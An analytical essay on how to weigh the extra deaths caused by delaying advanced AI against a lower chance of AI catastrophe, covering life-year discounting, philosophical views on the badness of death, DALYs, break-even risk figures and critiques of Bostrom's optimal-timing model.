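At a 3% discount rate, the high case falls from 76 billion life-years to about 1.8 billion. If the deaths happen 15 years from now, discounting for that wait as well reduces the total to about 1.1 billion. An estimate should discount both the years lost after the deaths and the wait before them, or neither.

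Earlier studies of the burden of disease also discounted future years at 3% and gave less weight to years in childhood and old age. An infant's death therefore counted as 33 years lost, although the reference table gave a newborn a life expectancy of more than 80. The GBD no longer discounts or weights years by age, so its YLL should not be added to discounted figures.

Whether to discount at all is disputed. Kuruc and Manley argue that if people in the future matter as much as people now, research on aging is just as important if it helps only later generations. They think steep discounting is one reason governments neglect it. Their objection is strongest when the years belong to different people. A person who cares less about her own 300th year than about next year does no injustice to anyone else, though she might later regret it.

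People may also value extra years less when they already expect many, even if they don't care when the years come. Bostrom observes that ten more years seem more desirable when added to a life of 30 years than to one of 1,390. Few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining life or killed them, and many might refuse even if winning also brought $10,000. He models this with a standard formula from economics, in which the value of *L* years is proportional to *L*^(1−*γ*). Health economists typically find that *γ* is about 0.26. Without discounting, 1,400 years would then be worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, rather than 35 times.

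The choice of discount rate affects the estimate more than any plausible disagreement about the death rate of young adults. If the treatments might add centuries of life, an estimate in life-years is therefore close to meaningless unless it states its discount rate.

### Whether death is worse at some ages

YLL rests on the moral assumption that a death is bad in proportion to the years it takes away. The philosopher Thomas Nagel gave the best-known defense of this general idea in his 1970 essay *Death*. Epicurus had argued that death can't be bad for us because we no longer exist once it comes. Nagel replied that a misfortune can consist in what a person misses. He imagined an intelligent man who is left with the mind of a contented infant after a brain injury. The man doesn't mind his condition, but most of us would think something terrible has happened to him.

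Nagel thought that Keats lost more by dying at 25 than Tolstoy did by dying at 82. But he denied that Tolstoy's loss was insignificant, since living longer could be good even if everyone dies within a few decades. On this view, death is worst for the young at today's death rates, but it would be about equally bad at every age if a treatment could have given everyone another 1,400 years.

Jeff McMahan disagrees about the very young, arguing in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) that the badness of a death depends partly on how strongly the victim is connected to their own future when they die. A 20-year-old woman has plans, memories and attachments that connect her with the person she would have become. A newborn has almost none, so its death is a smaller misfortune for it, even though it loses more years. Many people, especially parents, find this hard to accept. But it explains, as YLL alone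 can't, why a young adult's death can seem worse than a miscarriage.

McMahan's view also gives a reason to count distant centuries for less. Someone who lived to 1,000 might share few memories or aims with the person she was at 80. If so, at 80 she has only a weak stake in those later years. This resembles discounting, but it depends on psychological change rather than time itself, so the effect would be smaller for people whose memories and characters lasted.

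### Fair innings and the full cup

Other views consider how much life a person has already had. The "fair innings" argument, named after a player's turn to bat in cricket, holds that everyone is entitled to a normal lifespan, perhaps 70 years, and that people who have not reached it should come first when there isn't enough treatment for everyone. The philosopher John Harris discussed the argument in *The Value of Life* (1985), but also took seriously the opposing argument that everyone who wants to go on living has equally much to lose, whatever their age. In a 1997 article in *Health Economics*, the economist Alan Williams extended the idea to include the quality of the years, so that someone who reached 70 after decades of illness might still not have had a fair innings.

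Kuruc and Manley think the fair innings argument, that old people have already had their fair share of life, rests on zero-sum thinking, as though their longer lives took something away from the young. They argue that the young would benefit too, since they will one day be old. This is a good reply if there is enough of the treatment for everyone. But in the first years, when factories couldn't meet demand, a dose for a woman of 85 might well mean no dose for a man of 50, and the fair innings argument would apply again. That argument is better suited to deciding who gets a treatment first than to deciding how bad a delay is.

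Bostrom separates the fair innings argument from a stronger view he calls the "full cup". In the fair innings argument, a person's fair share of life depends on how long other people live, so it would rise if living to 500 became normal. On the full cup view, a person gains little from living much beyond about 70, however long others live. Since most people who die each year are over 70, the full cup view would remove most of the loss from an estimate of extra deaths.

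He gives several reasons for rejecting it. Old age today often brings illness, loneliness, pain and a loss of independence, so more years of it understandably have limited appeal. The treatments in question would remove many of these conditions, so people's dislike of old age as it is now is weak evidence of how they would value a healthy life at 120. Even now, very old people often value their lives highly. In a 1998 study, Joel Tsevat and colleagues asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up in exchange for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. People answering on the patients' behalf wrongly expected them to give up more. A year later, the surviving patients were even less willing to trade time for health.

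The study is decent evidence against the idea that life stops being worth much at 70. It can't show how people would feel after 300 years, and patients may refuse to trade away time out of fear of death as well as love of life. Kuruc and Manley offer a thought experiment about the first few extra decades. Suppose people had evolved to stay healthy for 20 years longer than they do. Nobody would then propose making everyone decline 20 years earlier to give life more meaning. If that proposal seems absurd, then 70 or 80 years probably seems like the right length for a life only because we are used to it.

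Bostrom also doubts that the years someone has already lived should weaken their claim to treatment. He imagines a child of 10 and an adult of 20 with the same genetic disease. Each would die at 30 without a therapy and at 50 with it, but only one dose exists. Their claims seem equal because the dose would give either of them the same total lifespan, so it seems wrong to favor the child merely because he has lived fewer years so far.

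If priority depends on the length of a person's whole life, the old may have the stronger claim to it. In rich countries, people who are now about 80 may have the shortest expected total lifespans, because children can expect decades of medical progress and centenarians have already outlived nearly everyone. The answer is less clear in poor countries, where many infants die. Giving priority to people with the fewest years left would favor the old and the sick even more.

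| View | Whose deaths count most at today's death rates |
|---|---|
| Every death counts the same | No age group's |
| Death is bad for the years it takes away | Newborns' |
| Death is bad in proportion to a present stake in the future | Those of older children and young adults |
| Fair innings | Those of people who die well before a normal lifespan |
| Full cup | Those of people under about 70 |
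| Priority to the shortest whole lives | In rich countries, often those of people around 80 |
| Priority to those with the fewest years left | Those of the oldest and sickest |

The first people to die because of a delay would mostly be old, so a delay looks much less harmful on the full cup view and more harmful on the last two views. If death is bad because of the years it takes away, a delay could look less or more harmful, depending on whether the treatment would have added seven years or 1,400.

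Kuruc and Manley point out that longer lives are good on a wider range of ethical views than larger populations are. Some philosophers judge the world by average well-being, and others care only about people who will exist whatever we decide. Both groups may see little value in creating another happy person but can still see value in giving an existing person more happy years. The life-years lost in a delay therefore matter even to people who reject most arguments about future generations.

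### Illness as well as death

A delay would also prolong illness. Disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs) combine the two:

DALYs = YLL + years lived with disability.

To calculate the second part, researchers multiply the time people spend with a condition by a weight between 0, for full health, and 1, for a state as bad as death. If chronic back pain has a weight of 0.1, ten years of it count as one lost year. Many economists instead use quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which count healthy time gained rather than lost. A year with that back pain would be worth 0.9 QALYs.

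The world lost 2.80 billion disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs) in 2023, of which 1.81 billion were years of life lost to early death and 990 million came from disability. The disability alone is equivalent to losing about six weeks of full health per person per year. According to *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*, back pain, depression and anxiety cause the most disability. They rarely appear as causes of death, so an estimate of extra deaths leaves them out almost entirely. Since 2010, the age-adjusted burden has risen by 63% for anxiety and 26% for depression.

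For modest treatments, illness could matter about as much as deaths. Suppose that in the middle case AI's treatments would relieve a quarter of the world's disability, or about 250 million healthy years per year. With a pass-through of 0.6 and a probability of 0.5, a one-year delay would lose about 75 million healthy years to illness, close to the 90 million lost to deaths if each person who died lost 10 years. In the high case without discounting, all 990 million years of disability would equal just over 1% of the 76 billion years lost to deaths. At a 3% discount, they would equal more than half the loss from deaths.

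Adding illness to death can count the same loss twice. Kuruc and Manley assume a hypothetical treatment that postpones decline by 20 years without changing how long it lasts. A person who misses the treatment loses 20 healthy years but spends no more time ill over a lifetime than someone who receives it. An estimate that includes those 20 years should not also include the illness that the treatment would only have postponed. Arthritis that a treatment would have cured permanently is a separate loss and belongs in the total.

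### When to report which

Counting deaths is better for checking a claim stated in deaths, such as 150,000 lives a day. A death count is also easier to defend when nobody knows how long the treatments would extend life, because it needs no reference life table or discount rate. But it can mislead if the treatments add only months, since it gives a death postponed by six months the same weight as one postponed by 50 years.

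Life-years are a better measure than deaths for comparing treatments of different strength, or for comparing a delay that mostly harms the old with a policy that mostly harms children. DALYs or QALYs are better still if the treatments would relieve a lot of non-fatal illness.

An estimate for a delay in advanced AI should give both deaths and life-years, because neither can be worked out from the other. It should also include how long each person would have lived with the treatment, the discount rate, and whether illness is counted. The middle case might be reported as "about 9 million extra deaths, and 90 million undiscounted life-years if each person would have gained 10 years, not counting illness." If the treatment reversed aging, the loss would be 13 billion undiscounted life-years, or about 300 million at a 3% discount rate from the date of death.

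## Weighing the extra deaths against a lower risk of catastrophe

A delay can also save lives if developers use the time to make advanced AI less likely to kill people. The break-even risk reduction is the fall in the chance of an AI catastrophe that would offset the extra deaths from a delay. For a catastrophe that would kill everyone,

break-even risk reduction = extra deaths ÷ world population.

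In the high case, a one-year delay causes 54 million extra deaths, about 0.66% of the world's 8.2 billion people. The delay would therefore prevent as many deaths as it causes, on average, if it cut the chance of everyone dying by 0.66 percentage points. If it cut that chance from 10% to 9%, it would prevent 82 million deaths on average, 28 million more than it causes.

| Case | Extra deaths from a one-year delay | Break-even risk reduction |
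|---|---|---|
| High | 54 million | 0.66 points (1 in 150) |
| Middle | 9 million | 0.11 points (1 in 900) |
| Low | 0.4 million | 0.005 points (1 in 20,000) |

These figures are a little too high, because missing a treatment adds deaths only if AI doesn't kill everyone anyway. If the risk after the delay is still 20%, the extra deaths happen in only 80% of possible futures, and the figure for the high case drops to 0.53 points. If the remaining risk is 50%, it drops to 0.33. But if the catastrophe would kill only half of humanity, the break-even figure doubles.

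When the treatments are modest, counting life-years instead of deaths lowers the risk reduction needed to offset the delay. In the middle case, 9 million people might each lose 10 years, or 90 million years. A catastrophe would take about 40 years from each of 8.2 billion people, or 328 billion years, so reducing the risk by 0.03 percentage points would be enough. In the high case, people who died from the delay or the catastrophe would each lose roughly 1,400 years, so the required reduction hardly changes.

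### What a year might do to the risk

Nobody knows whether a delay would reduce the risk by this much. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a leading AI company using the AI Futures Project's judgments. If the company develops its models at full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. In one alternative, it first puts all its computing power into safety research and then develops its models at the original pace, up to 12 months late. If safety research is just productive enough for this plan to keep the monthly risk below a set limit, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%.

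A fall of 67 points is about 100 times the high case's break-even figure. The catastrophe in Gan's model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, which people might survive. But even if only one such loss in ten killed everyone, the risk of extinction would fall by 6.7 points, about ten times the break-even figure.

The 75% is the judgment of a group that favors slowing down, and the 8% comes from a model fitted to that group's judgments. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much risk a given amount of safety research removes. Someone who thinks AI has a 0.5% chance of killing everyone should reject a one-year delay in the high case, because even eliminating the risk would not make up for 54 million deaths. In the middle case, the same person should accept the delay if it removed a little over a fifth of the risk.

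A delay could also increase the risk of catastrophe. Existing AI systems pose some danger while they are in use, and slower progress would prolong that danger by delaying better systems and safety methods. Bostrom adds that a pause might shift the work to less careful developers or military programs, or produce rules that add paperwork without making anyone safer. A delay that raised the risk would have no break-even point, because it would increase both the deaths from aging and disease and the expected deaths from catastrophe.

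Some of the reduction in risk might not require a delay. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a company that moves computing power from its customers to safety research and keeps developing stronger models on the original schedule. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the final period of rapid progress. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower. Patients would lose little unless the customers who lost computing power included the laboratories developing their treatments.

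### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People have 40 more years on average without it and 1,400 with it. Launching therefore increases their average remaining life if the chance *x* of immediate death for everyone satisfies

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means any risk below 97%. If a successful launch gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33%.

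The 97% figure is so high because the alternative is never having superintelligence. Most people who want a delay expect to build it eventually, so Bostrom then asks how long it is worth waiting. Before the launch, everyone has a mortality hazard of *m*₀ = 1/40 per year. A successful launch lowers it at once to *m*₁ = 1/1,400. A launch today would kill everyone with probability *p*₀, and safety research reduces this probability at a rate *r*. If the launch happens after *t* years, a person can expect to live

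(1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) × 1/*m*₁ years.

The part before the plus sign is the time people live before the launch. The rest is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow. This total is largest when

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately.

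Suppose the risk is 20% today and falls by 10% of its current value each year. Then *r* = −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, and

*t* = (1/0.105) × ln[0.2 × 0.1304/0.0243] ≈ 0.67 years,

or about eight months. The risk at launch would be 18.6%, only slightly lower than at the start.

To see why the model stops there, compare the gain and loss from waiting a little longer. At a risk of *p*, they are equal when

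*rp* = *m*₀(1 − *p*) − *m*₁.

The left side is the yearly fall in the chance that everyone dies. The right side is roughly the share of people who die during a year of waiting, multiplied by the chance that a launch would have saved them. At a risk of 18.6%, both sides are about 2 percentage points a year. This is the same break-even calculation as before, with a yearly death toll far above even that of the high case.

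### The death rate in the model

An annual hazard of 1/40 fits the average remaining lifespan but would mean about 205 million deaths a year, over three times the actual number. Nobody ages in the model, so people are as likely to die in the first year of waiting as in any later one. Economists call this a "perpetual youth" model. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), which also uses one, describes Olivier Blanchard's original version as elegant, "even if not fully realistic".

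About 0.75% of the world's people die each year. The rate among people alive today will rise as they age, perhaps to 0.8–0.9% in ten years. The table uses 0.75% and 0.9% in Bostrom's formula instead of his 2.5%.

| Risk today | Yearly fall in risk | Best wait at 2.5% | At 0.9% | At 0.75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | none | none | none |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 9.6 years | 11.4 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 18 years | 20 years |
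| 5% | 50% | 7 months | 2.1 years | 2.4 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.1 years | 4.4 years |

For a risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait grows from eight months to roughly 10 or 11 years. The risk at launch would then be 6% or 7% instead of 18.6%. The input matters less when safety research is fast, because the risk soon becomes small anyway. At a risk of 5% that falls slowly, launching immediately is still best in the model. The waits of 18 and 20 years are somewhat too long, because by then the death rate among people alive today would exceed 0.9%.

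The condition for when to stop waiting depends only on the hazard around the launch date, because a successful launch replaces all later hazards with 1/1,400. For a wait of about ten years, the right rate to use is therefore the death rate ten years from now, rather than one based on average remaining lifespan. It doesn't matter that a person with a 0.75% hazard for life would live an unrealistic 133 more years on average.

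This calculation uses Bostrom's formula but does not appear in his paper. Readers on the forum LessWrong raised many other objections to the paper, and Bostrom answered several, but nobody there questioned the figure of 1/40. One reader reprogrammed the model and found a different mistake in the paper's table, which gives the best wait as 14.3 years instead of 31.4 for a risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year.

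The model also leaves out the time needed for trials and rollout. Adding a fixed lag hardly changes the best wait if each year's delay in AI still delays treatments by a year. With a death rate of 0.75%, a 15-year lag lengthens the wait by little more than a month. Pass-through, the share of an AI delay that reaches patients, matters much more. If it were only 60%, as in the middle case, the best wait would be about 14 to 16 years instead of 10 or 11. That estimate is probably too high, since pass-through tends to rise with the length of the delay.

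The model also leaves out other ways to get the treatments. One LessWrong reader complained that Bostrom examines many rates of safety progress but never estimates the chance of major life extension without superintelligence. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but that it had been slow so far. The death rate, the pass-through and the chance of another route all justify a longer wait, so the launch date from his basic model is too early even for people who care only about their own survival.

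### Discounting, better lives and a later pause

Bostrom's more detailed models give optimal waits both longer and shorter than the eight-month result. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the best wait is 2.6 years, because discounting reduces the value of distant centuries but barely changes the loss from an early death. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, it is best to launch immediately. If we further assume that extra years are worth less to people who already expect many, the best wait becomes 1.1 years.

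Correcting the death rate also has less effect if life is better after launch. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good, replacing a 2.5% death rate with 0.75–0.9% gives a wait of about two years, much less than 10 or 11. People who wait then risk dying before the launch and also live each year until then less well than they could have. How much weight to give this depends on whether one expects superintelligence to improve ordinary life as much as it improves medicine. The assumptions about discounting and quality of life affect the decision, but they don't belong in an estimate of extra deaths.

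All of these results assume that safety research progresses at a constant rate. Bostrom's "multiphase model" lets that rate change. In it, progress is moderate until AGI exists, very rapid for weeks or months afterward, and fast for about another year, then slows as the easier problems run out. This is why he favors a short pause after AGI exists, while progress is fast. In some scenarios, reaching AGI sooner is even worthwhile because this productive period then starts earlier.

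The death rate probably matters less for these short pauses. Bostrom also tried a version in which the death rate drops to 1/1,400 as soon as AGI exists, before anyone deploys it. At a 3% discount rate, the best pauses became longer, "but not dramatically so". At a 1.5% discount rate, they lengthened more, especially when the initial risk was very high. The real death rate lies between 1/1,400 and 1/40, so using it should lengthen the pauses by less than Bostrom's version did.

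In another version, developers don't know how dangerous their system is and learn from safety tests. The best policy is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. This is more realistic than any fixed delay, but it works only if the developers are willing to act on a bad result.

A 90-year-old has far more to lose from a ten-year wait than a 20-year-old, so Bostrom finds that giving priority to the worse off, including the old and the sick, favors an earlier launch. The full cup view would favor a significantly later launch, because on that view the old have little to gain and the young could lose most of a normal life.

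### Future people and extinction

The most common objection is that the model counts only people who are already alive. The reader who reprogrammed it tested what would happen if they cared even moderately about later generations. Suppose they would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. In the example with a 20% risk, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years, and they can still expect to live another 1,008 years. (This is close to the wait that the real death rate gives, but for an unrelated reason. A model with both changes would recommend a longer wait than either does alone.)

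Bostrom replied that he doesn't consider the narrow view the whole truth about ethics, but thinks it deserves some weight and that its implications are worth working out even for people who reject it. He also argued that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. His critics answered that people can care less about future generations than about themselves and still think human extinction would be terrible. Another commenter cited a survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked in the simplest way, did not rate extinction as uniquely bad. The survey is evidence against assuming that most people give future generations enormous weight, but people could give them much less weight and still be willing to give up 10% of a very long life for their sake.

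A person who cares only about whether humanity survives can use nearly the same formula. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder that does this, in which people should keep waiting as long as safety research improves the chance of a good outcome by a larger proportion each year than other dangers reduce it. Ordinary deaths don't count among these dangers, because humanity survives them. For example, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats might together have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year. If AI's risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is then about 29 years, by which time AI's risk is just under 1%.

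If there were no other threats, waiting would be the best choice in the model for as long as safety continued to improve. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a related conclusion about economic growth. If nobody can reduce the risk of extinction to zero, a planner who wants the best for society may prefer not to develop transformative AI.

Footnote 21 of Bostrom's paper, which explains that the probability of catastrophe can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies, led to a different objection. The reader who had reprogrammed the model pointed out that a 97% chance that everyone dies, with a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years, therefore has the same value in the model as certainly killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live that long. Nearly everyone would find the certain killing monstrous. Yet for anyone who cares at all about future generations,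 the gamble is worse, because it will probably leave nobody alive.

Bostrom replied that the 97% figure shows only when launching raises life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, and that a lottery would leave some people with vastly longer lives than others. These are good reasons for treating the two choices differently, but they don't justify the assumption that only the expected number of deaths matters. The break-even figures also rest on that assumption, so a 0.66% chance of extinction counts as exactly as bad as 54 million separate deaths. If extinction is worse than the sum of the individual deaths, a smaller reduction in risk would justify the delay.

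The same reader worried that launching would never be the best choice under the model, because a calculation that gives a three-year wait today might give another three-year wait next year, when the average person would again have 40 years left. This criticism seems mistaken, because the risk will have fallen by then. In the eight-month example, someone who repeated the calculation after eight months would start with a risk of 18.6%, and the best choice would then be to launch at once.

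### Consent, and how people use the model

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He admits that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they risk everyone's life. He doubts they would get it, and he expects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000.

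Jan Kulveit, another reader, had made a similar point, arguing that the surgery analogy leaves out the patient's own wishes. Bostrom replied that a patient may make the final decision but can still benefit from an analysis of the risks. That is a fair defense of doing the calculation, but it doesn't settle who should decide. Consent is also a problem for a delay, since people who will die waiting for a treatment haven't agreed to wait. But a majority could end a delay it regretted, which wouldn't be possible after a launch that killed everyone.

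Kulveit and Häggström also worry about how people will use the paper. Bostrom warns in the conclusion that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy, but Kulveit expects people to quote it in favor of acceleration. Häggström objects to the passage in which Bostrom limits the paper to people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. He thinks it would let Bostrom disown the reckless policies that the calculations favor, and he holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this part first. There is some evidence for Kulveit's worry. Within days of the paper's release, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark covered it in his newsletter *Import AI 445* (2026) under the headline "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it", although he added below the headline that a pause near the end might make sense.
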